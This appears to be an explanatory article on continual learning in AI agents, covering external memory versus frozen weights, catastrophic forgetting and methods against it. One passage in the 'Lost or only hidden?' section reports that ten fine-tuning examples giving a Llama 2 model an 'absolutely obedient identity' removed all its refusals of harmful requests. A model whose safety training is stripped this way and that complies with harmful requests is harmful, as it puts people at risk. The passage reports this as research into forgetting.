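# Continual Learning in Deployed AI Agents: Persistent Shared Memory versus Training Once

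## What it means for a deployed agent to learn

Continual learning is a system's ability to improve from its own experience while keeping the useful things it has already learned. The term comes from research on neural networks that learn one task after another. More recently, it has also come to cover whether AI agents, programs that carry out work over many steps, can get better at their jobs while in use. Most agents cannot do this by changing the neural network they run on, because the developer stops training it before release. However, many can save information in files or databases that later runs of the same agent, or other agents, will read. It is still unclear how far this written memory can replace further training.

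### Weights, context and sessions

Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text in response to text. As the AI news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, such a network consists of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them little by little, over a vast body of text, until the network responds usefully. Developers then usually adjust them further so that the model behaves acceptably, for instance by using people's ratings of its answers.

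After release, a model's weights stay fixed, which makes it a frozen model. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights. This was still normal in October 2026, when a column in the Indian business daily Mint, *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, pointed out that the documents people give a model and the preferences they ask it to remember do not become part of the model itself.

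Developers have reasons to freeze a model's weights. According to Transformer, if every piece of user feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning ones would gradually wear away its original training. Freezing also gives safety testers a fixed model to test. The abstract of a 2025 conference talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, warns that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, unchanging base model.

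A frozen model can still adapt temporarily. Apart from its weights, it can use only what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at one time. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest windows hold one to two million tokens, and two million is roughly 25 novels. If the window contains a few worked examples, the model will often follow their pattern on the next case, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated it in 2020.

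To turn a model into an agent, engineers surround it with software called a harness. The harness assembles the text that goes into the context window, carries out the model's actions (such as querying a database or editing a file), and puts the results back into the window for the model to use in its next step. One continuous run of this loop is a session, and the full record of an attempt at a task is a trajectory. When a session ends, the harness discards the context. The next session begins with the same weights and an empty window, so nothing from earlier sessions carries over unless it was stored outside the model.

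Training once means putting all the learning into the weights before release and starting every later task from that same state. The alternative is to let experience accumulate across tasks. People sometimes call training once a "one-shot" approach, which is confusing because "one-shot learning" in machine learning already means learning something from a single example, and a model trained once may have seen trillions of tokens.

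### A general form for the update

A compact definition, wide enough for both kinds of learning, comes from the CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of whether agents improve with experience. It describes a learner by two things: its weights, written θ, and whatever it has stored outside the weights, written s. After the n-th batch of experience, e, an update rule U produces new values of both:

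(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Experience here can include the agent's tool calls and their results, as well as rewards, corrections or training examples. One batch may combine many interactions. The harness holds the stored state s, which can contain memories, reusable skills and other information, and later places parts of it in the model's context.

Most of the older research concerns changes to θ. It has had to deal with a problem that researchers described in 1989: later training can overwrite what earlier training put into the same weights. For a frozen model the rule reduces to

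Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

so that only the stored state changes. Agent methods that keep lessons and skills in this way date from 2023, and all 17 agent set-ups that the CLE Team tested were of this type. An agent with no memory is the limiting case, in which the update returns θ and s just as they were. Much current work stays on the side of s or of the context window. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats continual learning as context management, which is to say as a matter of getting the right text in front of the model.

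Not everyone would call a change in s learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights, and compares a model that consults saved notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. I think *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) offers a more useful test. It proposes judging a memory by whether it improves what the agent does later, rather than by what it can retrieve.

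By that standard, a note that makes the next session go better counts as learning wherever it is stored, but a diary that no later session acts on does not.

The same paper distinguishes where experience persists from what form it takes. Experience can persist in the context window, in the network's cached internal activations, in an external store, or in weights that keep changing after release. Text that a harness fetches from a database into the context window still counts as external memory, because it persists in the database. The stored content can be episodic (records of particular events), semantic (facts), or procedural (how to do something). Episodic memory keeps the most detail, while semantic and procedural memory lose some detail but can be used more widely.

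### An invented example: the column in cents

Suppose a small company uses an agent to answer questions about its sales database, which has a table called "orders" with a column called "amount". Someone asks for the revenue in March, and the agent adds up the column for that month and gets 48,210,000. Before reporting $48.2 million, it checks one order against its invoice. The table gives the amount as 1,999, but the invoice is for $19.99. The column is in cents, so the company took in $482,100.

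The agent gets its totals right for the rest of that session because the discovery is in its context window. Whether it keeps the discovery afterwards depends on the design.

If the model is frozen and the agent has no memory, the discovery is lost when the session ends. When someone asks about April the next day, the weights are the same, the context window is empty and the column is still called "amount". The agent may check an invoice again, or it may report a figure a hundred times too large. It is as likely to make the mistake as it was on the first day, however many times it has already found the answer.

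Alternatively, someone could turn the trajectory into training examples and train the model further. If this works, θ changes, and later sessions handle the column correctly without reading anything. But the same model may also serve a company whose "amount" column is in dollars, and the change could affect its sessions too. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that once an experience is spread across the weights, its scope is hard to pin down, and tracing or deleting it is much harder than in an external store. If the first company converts its table to dollars next year, there is no single entry in the weights to delete. The extra training may also damage unrelated abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

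In the third design the agent writes a note before the session ends, and the harness supplies it to later sessions. Only s changes. The note could take any of the three forms:

- Episode: "The March total came out at $48.2 million. Order 1043 has amount 1,999 and its invoice is for $19.99."
- Fact: "orders.amount is in cents."
- Procedure: "Before reporting a total from orders, divide by 100 and check one row against its invoice."

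The fact is the shortest, but it omits the evidence that the episode preserves. The procedure would catch a later change of units if the agent actually does the check. Anyone at the company can read, correct or delete the note. A second agent with access to the same file can avoid the mistake without having made it, but a wrong note would reach that agent just as easily. The note helps only if the agent writes it, the harness finds it at the right moment, the model acts on it, and it is still true.

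### How serious is the gap?

People who follow AI closely disagree about how much it matters that models do not learn in use. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Patel had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his interview podcast, and he complained that they did not improve as an employee would. A model might pick up his taste halfway through co-writing an essay, but lose that understanding by the end of the session.

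He doubted that notes would fix this. He compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by letting a beginner make one attempt, then sending them away and giving their written instructions to the next beginner. Nobody would play well on a first try just from reading those instructions, he argued, however good they became. He estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does.

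Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, treated continual learning as similarly important when he spoke to Patel in November 2025. He said that humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He therefore pictured superintelligence as a mind that can learn any job through trial and error after it is deployed, rather than one that already knows every job. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". This claim is broader than Patel's because it concerns how well models generalise as well as what they retain.

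Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more optimistic. Transformer reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and that Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Others thought the problem mattered less than the attention to it suggested. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that models could transform the world without continual learning.

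In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that broad training plus in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. His example was programming, where a new employee might need six months to understand a codebase that a model reads into its context. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning itself, in which a single model learns on the job, within a year or two. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase already serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have.

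Much of the disagreement is about that reply. One line is enough to record that a column is in cents, and an agent that reads it has everything it needs. But it may be impossible to write down all of a video editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy. Most jobs involve both kinds of knowledge, and neither Patel nor Amodei gave a measurement of how much of each.

Patel has since kept his position but expects faster progress. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), he granted that updating weights might be unnecessary if six months of work could fit in a context window, but argued that it would not fit, partly because the memory a context needs grows with every token. He acknowledged that some products do learn in use. The code editor Cursor keeps training its autocomplete model on more than 400 million requests a day, but they all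 teach it only which edits people accept. He sketched a system for the end of 2027 that works alongside someone for a week and then, if the person approves, distils what it learned into its weights. In August, Patel (2026) repeated in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that agents limited to passing written notes between sessions could not do whole jobs as competently as people.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), also thinks agents must keep learning, but he is more hopeful that they can do so by updating their weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his co-founder at the start-up Oak Lab, argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations of it need constant updating. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

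The technology newsletter Stratechery took a position between the camps in 2026. Its author had found that Claude could not take in how expensive computer memory had become and kept advising him to wait for prices to fall. He concluded that a model that does not update its weights is not AGI, but he was open to the idea that a model with a harness and a large set of notes might be.

Douglas's forecast is the easiest to check, but the result depends on what counts as a solution. Models still ship with frozen weights, so the kind of solution Patel wants has not arrived. If written memory counts, agents now carry experience from one session to the next, though the best of them cleared fewer than half the levels of the Continual Learning Exam. In a podcast conversation covered by the Chinese site Huxiu in *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), Douglas said that he had been writing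 code line by line 18 months earlier, whereas models could now do one or two days' work on their own, like a junior member of the team. That describes how much a model can do within a task, but a junior colleague would also remember the work the following week.

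## Why training on new experience erases old learning

Catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of old abilities during new training, is one of the main obstacles to letting a deployed agent learn by changing its weights. It happens because a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, and ordinary training adjusts those weights to fit only the current data.

### How the damage happens

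Each weight in a neural network contributes to many responses, and each response depends on many weights, so changing the weights to learn something new can also change old responses. Adding a record to a database leaves the others unchanged because each record has its own place. Sharing weights lets a network that has learned about robins and canaries give sensible answers about sparrows, because similar things activate many of the same units. But French (1999) reviewed the first decade of research in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* and identified this same sharing as the root cause of forgetting.

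Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. At each step the training program computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η∇L_B(w)

Here w stands for the weights (θ in the previous section), L_B is the loss on a new task B, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The rule has no term for an older task A, so if changing a weight lowers the loss on B, the rule changes that weight, however much A depended on it.

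Suppose that training on B has changed the weights by Δw in total. For small changes, A's loss is now approximately

L_A(w + Δw) ≈ L_A(w) + ∇L_A(w)ᵀΔw + ½ ΔwᵀHΔw

The middle term on the right is the gradient of A's loss multiplied by the change. If the network had learned A well, w is near a minimum of A's loss, where the gradient is almost zero, so this term nearly vanishes and leaves ½ ΔwᵀHΔw. The Hessian matrix H describes how sharply A's loss curves in each direction away from w. At a minimum of A's loss, ½ ΔwᵀHΔw cannot be negative, so the loss rises or, at best, stays the same. Doubling Δw quadruples any increase in A's loss.

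How much a network forgets task A while learning task B depends on the direction its weights move as well as the distance. The weights of a large network can usually move in many directions with almost no change in A's loss. Forgetting happens when learning B moves them in a direction where A's loss rises steeply, and gradient descent on B does nothing to prevent this.

Training often stops before a model reaches the minimum for every old ability. The middle term is then not zero and can be negative, so learning B can improve A. The formula can also understate the harm when the weights move a longer distance. French describes "weight cliffs", places where even a short move radically disrupts what the network had learned.

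### Two tasks and two weights

The smallest useful example uses a network with two weights. Its output, w·x, is the sum of each weight times its input. The loss is half the squared error. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 1. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 0.

Training on B starts from w = (0.5, 0.5), which fits A exactly. The gradient of B's loss is B's error times B's input. B's second input is zero, so training on B never changes the second weight. It shrinks the first weight until B's output is 0, ending at w = (0, 0.5). A's output falls from 1 to 0.5.

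| Training | Final weights | A's output (target 1) | A's loss | B's output (target 0) | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| A, then B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B mixed | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives the same loss. For task A, every entry of H is 1, so ½ ΔwᵀHΔw is half the square of the sum of the two changes. With Δw = (−0.5, 0), that is ½ × 0.25 = 0.125. The change (−0.5, +0.5) would have left the loss on A unchanged, because its two parts sum to zero. It leads to (0, 1), which solves both tasks.

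Training on a mixture of the two tasks finds that solution. As soon as B's gradient lowers the first weight, A's output drops below 1, and A's gradient raises the second weight to compensate. The network could fit both tasks, and it forgot A only because A's example was missing while it learned B. Capacity would be the problem if there were a third task with the input (0, 1) and the target 0, because no pair of weights can fit all three tasks, whatever the training order.

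In this example, the tasks interfere because their inputs overlap. One training step on B changes A's output by −η times B's error times x_A·x_B, which measures the overlap. If B's input had been (1, −1), the overlap would have been zero and training on B could not have disturbed A. Much of the early work that French reviews therefore tried to reduce the overlap between a network's internal patterns. The drawback is that the network also needs overlap to apply what it learns about robins to sparrows.

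### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 with simple arithmetic. As French describes the experiment, they trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve adding one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it had learned them thoroughly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within one to five trials of the new sums, its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial, zero.

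McCloskey and Cohen also compared a network with people. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had asked people to learn pairs such as "dax" and "regal", then a new partner for each nonsense word. People forgot the old pairs gradually. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) reports that they could still recall more than half of the old pairs when they had stopped improving on the new list. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost almost all the old pairs before it got a single new one right, even though its input indicated which list was in use. When they trained it on both lists together, it learned all the pairs.

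This second task resembles the problem of the two companies, where one company's "amount" column holds cents and the other's holds dollars. The question is nearly the same in both cases, and the right answer depends on a small part of the context.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. He also found that as the networks learned more, they did not get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones, and sometimes got worse.

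These networks were tiny and learned arbitrary facts from scratch, whereas a person learning sums already knows a good deal about numbers. French cites 1993 work in which McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain. New items from that domain then caused no catastrophic interference, because they resembled what the network had already learned. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which start from very broad training, would forget less.

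### Fast and slow learning in the brain

People can learn a new fact in one go without losing the old ones. McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain does this with two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores particular experiences in patterns that overlap little. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later reactivates its stored patterns, mixed in with other experience, and each reactivation changes the neocortex slightly. Their theory, complementary learning systems, built on David Marr's earlier ideas (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016).

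To show why the slow system must learn slowly, McClelland and colleagues took a network trained on basic facts about plants and animals and taught it that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they repeatedly presented only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly, but it also began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as if they swam and could not fly. When they mixed the penguin facts into continued training on everything else, the network took much longer to learn them, with little damage to what it had already learned.

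The evidence from brains fits this account reasonably well. Damage to the hippocampus can erase recent memories while leaving old ones intact. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience performed as if they had never had it, while rats with later damage did much better. In some human patients, the memory loss reached back 15 years or more, which suggests that the transfer to the neocortex can be very slow. Recordings from sleeping rats show groups of hippocampal cells repeating patterns of activity from earlier exploration.

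Some kinds of animal learning are subject to catastrophic forgetting. French describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second delay no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, as if nothing of the original learning was left. Rats that had learned both delays during the same period could later switch between them quickly.

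Written memory resembles the hippocampus in that a note can store a single experience without disturbing the model's weights. The comparison fails if the model stays frozen, however, because the slower system, here the weights, never learns from the notes. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, propose using an external memory for rapid learning and occasionally training the model on what has accumulated there. They argue that a model that never changes cannot adapt to fundamental shifts in its data or in what users need. They present the design as a research programme rather than a working system, and the occasional training would still have to avoid erasing what the model learned earlier.

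### Loss of plasticity

Researchers describe the general difficulty as a tension between stability (keeping old learning) and plasticity (taking in new learning). Catastrophic forgetting is a failure of stability. A network can also lose plasticity, so that after long training it learns new things poorly or not at all. Dorovatas and colleagues list this as a separate obstacle to frequent weight updates, citing Dohare and colleagues (2024).

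One way a network can lose some of its ability to learn involves a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training leaves that input negative for every example, the gradient for the unit's incoming weights is zero, and further examples do not adjust them. A network with many units in this state has fewer left to learn with.

An agent that updates its weights for years needs to pass separate tests for forgetting and lost plasticity. A developer can detect forgetting by retesting the network on the old task. Detecting lost plasticity requires training the old network and a fresh one on the same new task to see whether the old one lags behind. The two-weight network forgot half of A's answer but learned B perfectly, so its plasticity was fine. Freezing all the weights would have preserved A but made B impossible to learn.

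### How much do language models forget?

Small language models can still forget as abruptly as the networks of 1989. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with two million weights on four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next.

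Forgetting is milder with the training that developers actually give large models. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models before and after almost 30 cases of further training, using 12 public benchmarks. They tracked each question separately because learning one fact does not make up for losing another, and an average score can hide both changes. Their measure of forgetting, F, is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly afterwards.

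On multiple-choice tests some of these changes are luck. Two models guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would produce an F of 25% without either knowing anything. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the changes due to guessing:

F_chance = (1 − a_before)(1 − a_after) / (k − 1)

where a is the accuracy and k the number of options. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, this removes two percentage points.

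After the correction, forgetting was low to moderate in most cases. Training general models further on code or mathematics caused a little forgetting in most subjects, with more in the mathematics models. Training models to follow instructions mainly hurt their performance on questions about culture and general knowledge, while their mathematics improved. Training base models to reason step by step greatly improved their mathematics and logic but caused large losses on culture. Some losses were failures to answer properly. For example, a model specialised in code might answer a question about who was president of the United States and then continue by writing program code.

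Knowledge benchmarks can miss most of the damage. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters (weights) on legal and medical material mixed with general examples. After the legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a broad test of knowledge but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests. The results depended heavily on the training method and model family. The table gives average changes, relative to the original model, after instruction fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example answers) on the legal mixture.

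| What changed | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering what a full answer needs | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Not all of these changes are harmful, as Thede and colleagues acknowledge, since a lawyer may want a shorter answer. Other changes are harder to justify. On tasks with incomplete instructions, Gemma's tendency to attempt an answer fell by 54.9%. Llama's ability to keep track of commitments over several turns of conversation fell by 16.6%, which would matter a great deal in an agent. Its ability to use tools fell less, by 7.2%.

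Under matched conditions, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, lowered scores by an average of 2.71%, compared with 12.66% for instruction fine-tuning. Replacing the legal material with general training data did not reliably reduce forgetting, so the narrowness of the new subject cannot fully explain it.

The effect of model size on forgetting is less clear. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models usually forgot somewhat less, but an earlier study by Luo and colleagues, which Harmon and colleagues cite, found that forgetting increased with size. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship.

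Marek and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They estimate that a language model can store only two to four bits per parameter, so a small model trained for a very long time may have little room left. They tested this with models of six million parameters that had learned mostly English and then trained on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Among models with equal loss after pretraining, the larger ones forgot less.

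This matters because developers often train small models for very long periods to make them cheap to run, sometimes on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. But spare room alone does not protect old learning. The two-weight network had enough room and still forgot, and Marek and colleagues found that including old material in the training helped much more than size did. Lower learning rates also caused less forgetting but took longer to reach the same result.

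### Lost or only hidden?

A model that stops giving the right answer may still have it stored in its weights. Researchers suspected this early on. French reports that Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how quickly a network relearned what it had apparently forgotten, and found that it often did so very quickly. Later work showed that some forgetting removes the stored information itself.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues taught a model facts about 100,000 fictitious people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To see what remained, they briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Even when they did this at the end of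 the new training, the model got about 96% right. The retraining had not included those answers, so the model must have kept them.

New training can also erase safety training. Zheng and colleagues took a Llama 2 chat model that refused every harmful request in a standard test and trained it on ten examples that gave it a new, absolutely obedient identity. After that, it refused none of the requests. Training it on ten refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. This suggests that a model's safety training can be restored with few examples, but the model remains unsafe until someone notices the problem and retrains it.

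Sometimes the old answers return without any help. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two groups of fictitious people. Each group's hometowns, employers and other details came from a separate set of possible answers. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from the second set. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined for good.

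Their explanation starts from the overlap between inputs, as in the two-weight example. If h_a is the network's internal representation of an old fact, then training on n new facts moves it at the rate

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b·k_a) δ_b

where k_a and k_b represent the old and new questions and δ_b is the error signal from new fact b. Questions such as "The hometown of [name] is [city]" share most of their wording, so all the overlaps k_b·k_a are large. Early in training the errors also agree, because they all favour the second set of answers. Every old representation therefore shifts the same way. Answers from the first set lose out to those from the second, but the differences between the old facts survive.

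Normalisation, a step that rescales each representation to a fixed size, reverses the common shift. Because the size is fixed, a growing shift leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Telling the new facts apart depends on that part, so once the model has learned them individually, further training shrinks the shift again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the lasting loss. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

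OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text, showed a similar pattern, but whether its old knowledge recovered depended on the new material. When the model learned random facts about invented people, its old knowledge dipped and then recovered. When it learned which companies made certain real products, its old knowledge kept declining even after it had learned every new fact. Removing the single strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old knowledge, while removing a random direction did nothing.

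Palit and colleagues think the difference lies in how predictable the new facts were. The kind of product partly predicts the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful and training never removed it. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of facts also differed in other ways. If they are right, a deployed agent is likely to face the worse case, because most of what it could learn from a company's products, customers or databases follows such patterns.

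## Methods for training a network without erasing what it knows

Ordinary training on a new task B does nothing to preserve what a network learned from an older task A. Some methods address this by keeping part of A's data and training on it again. Others penalise changes to the weights that matter most to A, or put the new learning into weights that A hardly uses. More recent methods train a model on its own answers, which usually does less damage than training it on another source's, or build networks in which some weights keep changing during use. Most of the tests use models far smaller than those in commercial agents, but the company that makes the code editor Cursor already updates its models from live use several times a day.

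### Replaying old data

The simplest remedy, called replay, is to store examples from earlier training and mix them into later training. The mixed training in the previous section was an example of replay. It brought the two-weight network to (0, 1) because A's gradient countered any change that harmed A. Any share of A's example in the mixture eventually leads there, since only (0, 1) gives zero loss on both tasks, but a small share takes longer. The proportions matter more when the tasks conflict, as with the two companies' "amount" columns.

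Dorovatas and colleagues note that replay became the dominant method because it works well. But the data to store and replay grows in proportion to the number of tasks, as *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) points out. Replay is more complicated for language models, according to *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025), because developers train them in several rounds. It has to preserve both what the model learned from its original text and the instruction-following it learned later. A company that adapts another developer's model may have none of the earlier training data. It can use an older copy of the model to generate substitute examples, a method called pseudo-rehearsal, but these will include the copy's mistakes.

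### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues developed at DeepMind, replaces the old data with a record of how much each weight mattered. Training on B then minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − w_A,ᵢ)²

where w_A holds the weights as they were after learning A, λ sets how much A counts relative to B, and Fᵢ is the importance of weight i to A. The added term acts like a set of springs that pull the weights back towards their old values, with stiffer springs on the more important ones.

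Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) measures each weight's importance to an earlier task A using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum of A's loss, this matrix matches the Hessian, which describes the loss's curvature. The diagonal describes only what happens when each weight changes alone. A developer can estimate it by averaging squared gradients over A's data, then discard the data and keep each weight's trained value and importance.

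The two-weight network shows what the diagonal leaves out. For task A, every entry of H is 1, so both springs have a stiffness of 1. If λ is also 1, training on B minimises

½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²

and ends at (0.25, 0.5). The network now half-fails both tasks, because its output is 0.75 for A instead of 1, and 0.25 for B instead of 0. A larger λ only moves the error from A to B. The full matrix, by contrast, puts no penalty on changes that cancel out for A, so training finds (0, 1).

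| Training on B | Final weights | A's output (target 1) | B's output (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Diagonal penalty, λ = 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Diagonal penalty, λ = 9 | (0.45, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Full-matrix penalty | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The full matrix is too big to store for a large model because it has an entry for every pair of weights. A model with a billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up two million terabytes at two bytes each. The diagonal has only one entry per weight, so it takes up as much space as the model itself.

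The diagonal approximation used in elastic weight consolidation (EWC) can still be good enough when a network has many spare weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it on further versions of the task, each with the pixels of every image shuffled in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier versions. Penalising changes to all weights equally protected the first version but left the network unable to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned a long series of versions with only a modest rise in errors.

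"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) by training an agent on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. With ordinary training, the agent's total score stayed below 1 out of 10, whereas with EWC it learned several games. However, the EWC agent also had a module to recognise which game it was playing, a few weights reserved for each game, and short-term replay.

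Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original study under the same title and confirmed, on shuffled and rotated digits, that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but makes new learning slightly less efficient. This loss of efficiency is likely to grow with the number of tasks. Each task adds its own penalty for changing the weights important to it, and since no importance value is negative, the total resistance to change can only increase.

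### Updating only a few weights

Another approach leaves the old weights alone and adds new ones. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original model stays frozen. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, the adapter trains 131,072 numbers, where full finetuning would train 16.8 million. In the two-weight network, an adapter for task B could hold the correction (−0.5, 0). If the network applies this correction only to task B, it gets both tasks right.

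This works only if the system applies the right adapter. A company with its own adapter could store the fact that its column is in cents without affecting other companies, but it would not benefit from what their adapters had learned. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists the faults that such designs introduce, including choosing the wrong module and conflicts when developers merge several modules. A single adapter trained on one task after another can also forget earlier tasks, and it has little capacity. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that LoRA forgets less than full finetuning but also learns less.

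Lin and colleagues tried to get more room without more interference by using memory layers, which are part of the network's weights, not written notes. They replaced one of the 22 feed-forward layers in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a pool of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. For every token, the layer runs four parallel lookups, each of which finds the 32 slots that best match its current input, and combines the contents of those slots.

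Updating every slot that a new fact activates still caused catastrophic forgetting, because some slots do general work such as handling grammar. The method therefore ranks slots with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(|B| + 1) / (b(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) counts how often the current batch uses slot i, |B| is the number of background batches of general text (1,000 in the experiment), and b(i) is how many of them use the slot. If all 1,000 background batches use a slot, its score is zero no matter how often the current batch uses it, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

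In the main test, Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each as a batch of paraphrases, and then measured how far its score fell on a separate set of general questions. Full finetuning lowered the score by 89%, LoRA by 71%, and sparse memory finetuning, which updated at most 500 slots per step, by 11%. The sparse method learned at least as many new facts as the other two. It also forgot less when the models learned from 1,824 passages from Wikipedia articles.

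Part of the advantage came from a simpler optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes), which helped the sparse method but not the other two. The sparse method still performed better when all three used the same optimiser.

The model in this experiment had memory layers from the start, which most existing models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning (2026)* adds them to models that have already been trained. These models also learned quickly and forgot little, while full finetuning produced little learning and badly damaged mathematical reasoning. Both papers mainly test the learning of facts. A fact may fit in a few hundred memory slots, but it is less clear that the same is true of a skill such as debugging an unfamiliar program.

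### Training on the model's own answers

The choice of training data also affects forgetting. Supervised finetuning trains a model to imitate answers that someone else wrote. In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it produces itself. Reinforcement learning usually works this way, making rewarded answers more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised finetuning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and barely changed the benchmark scores. Supervised finetuning reached similar levels only by losing older abilities,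 and the loss was greatest when the new task was mathematics.

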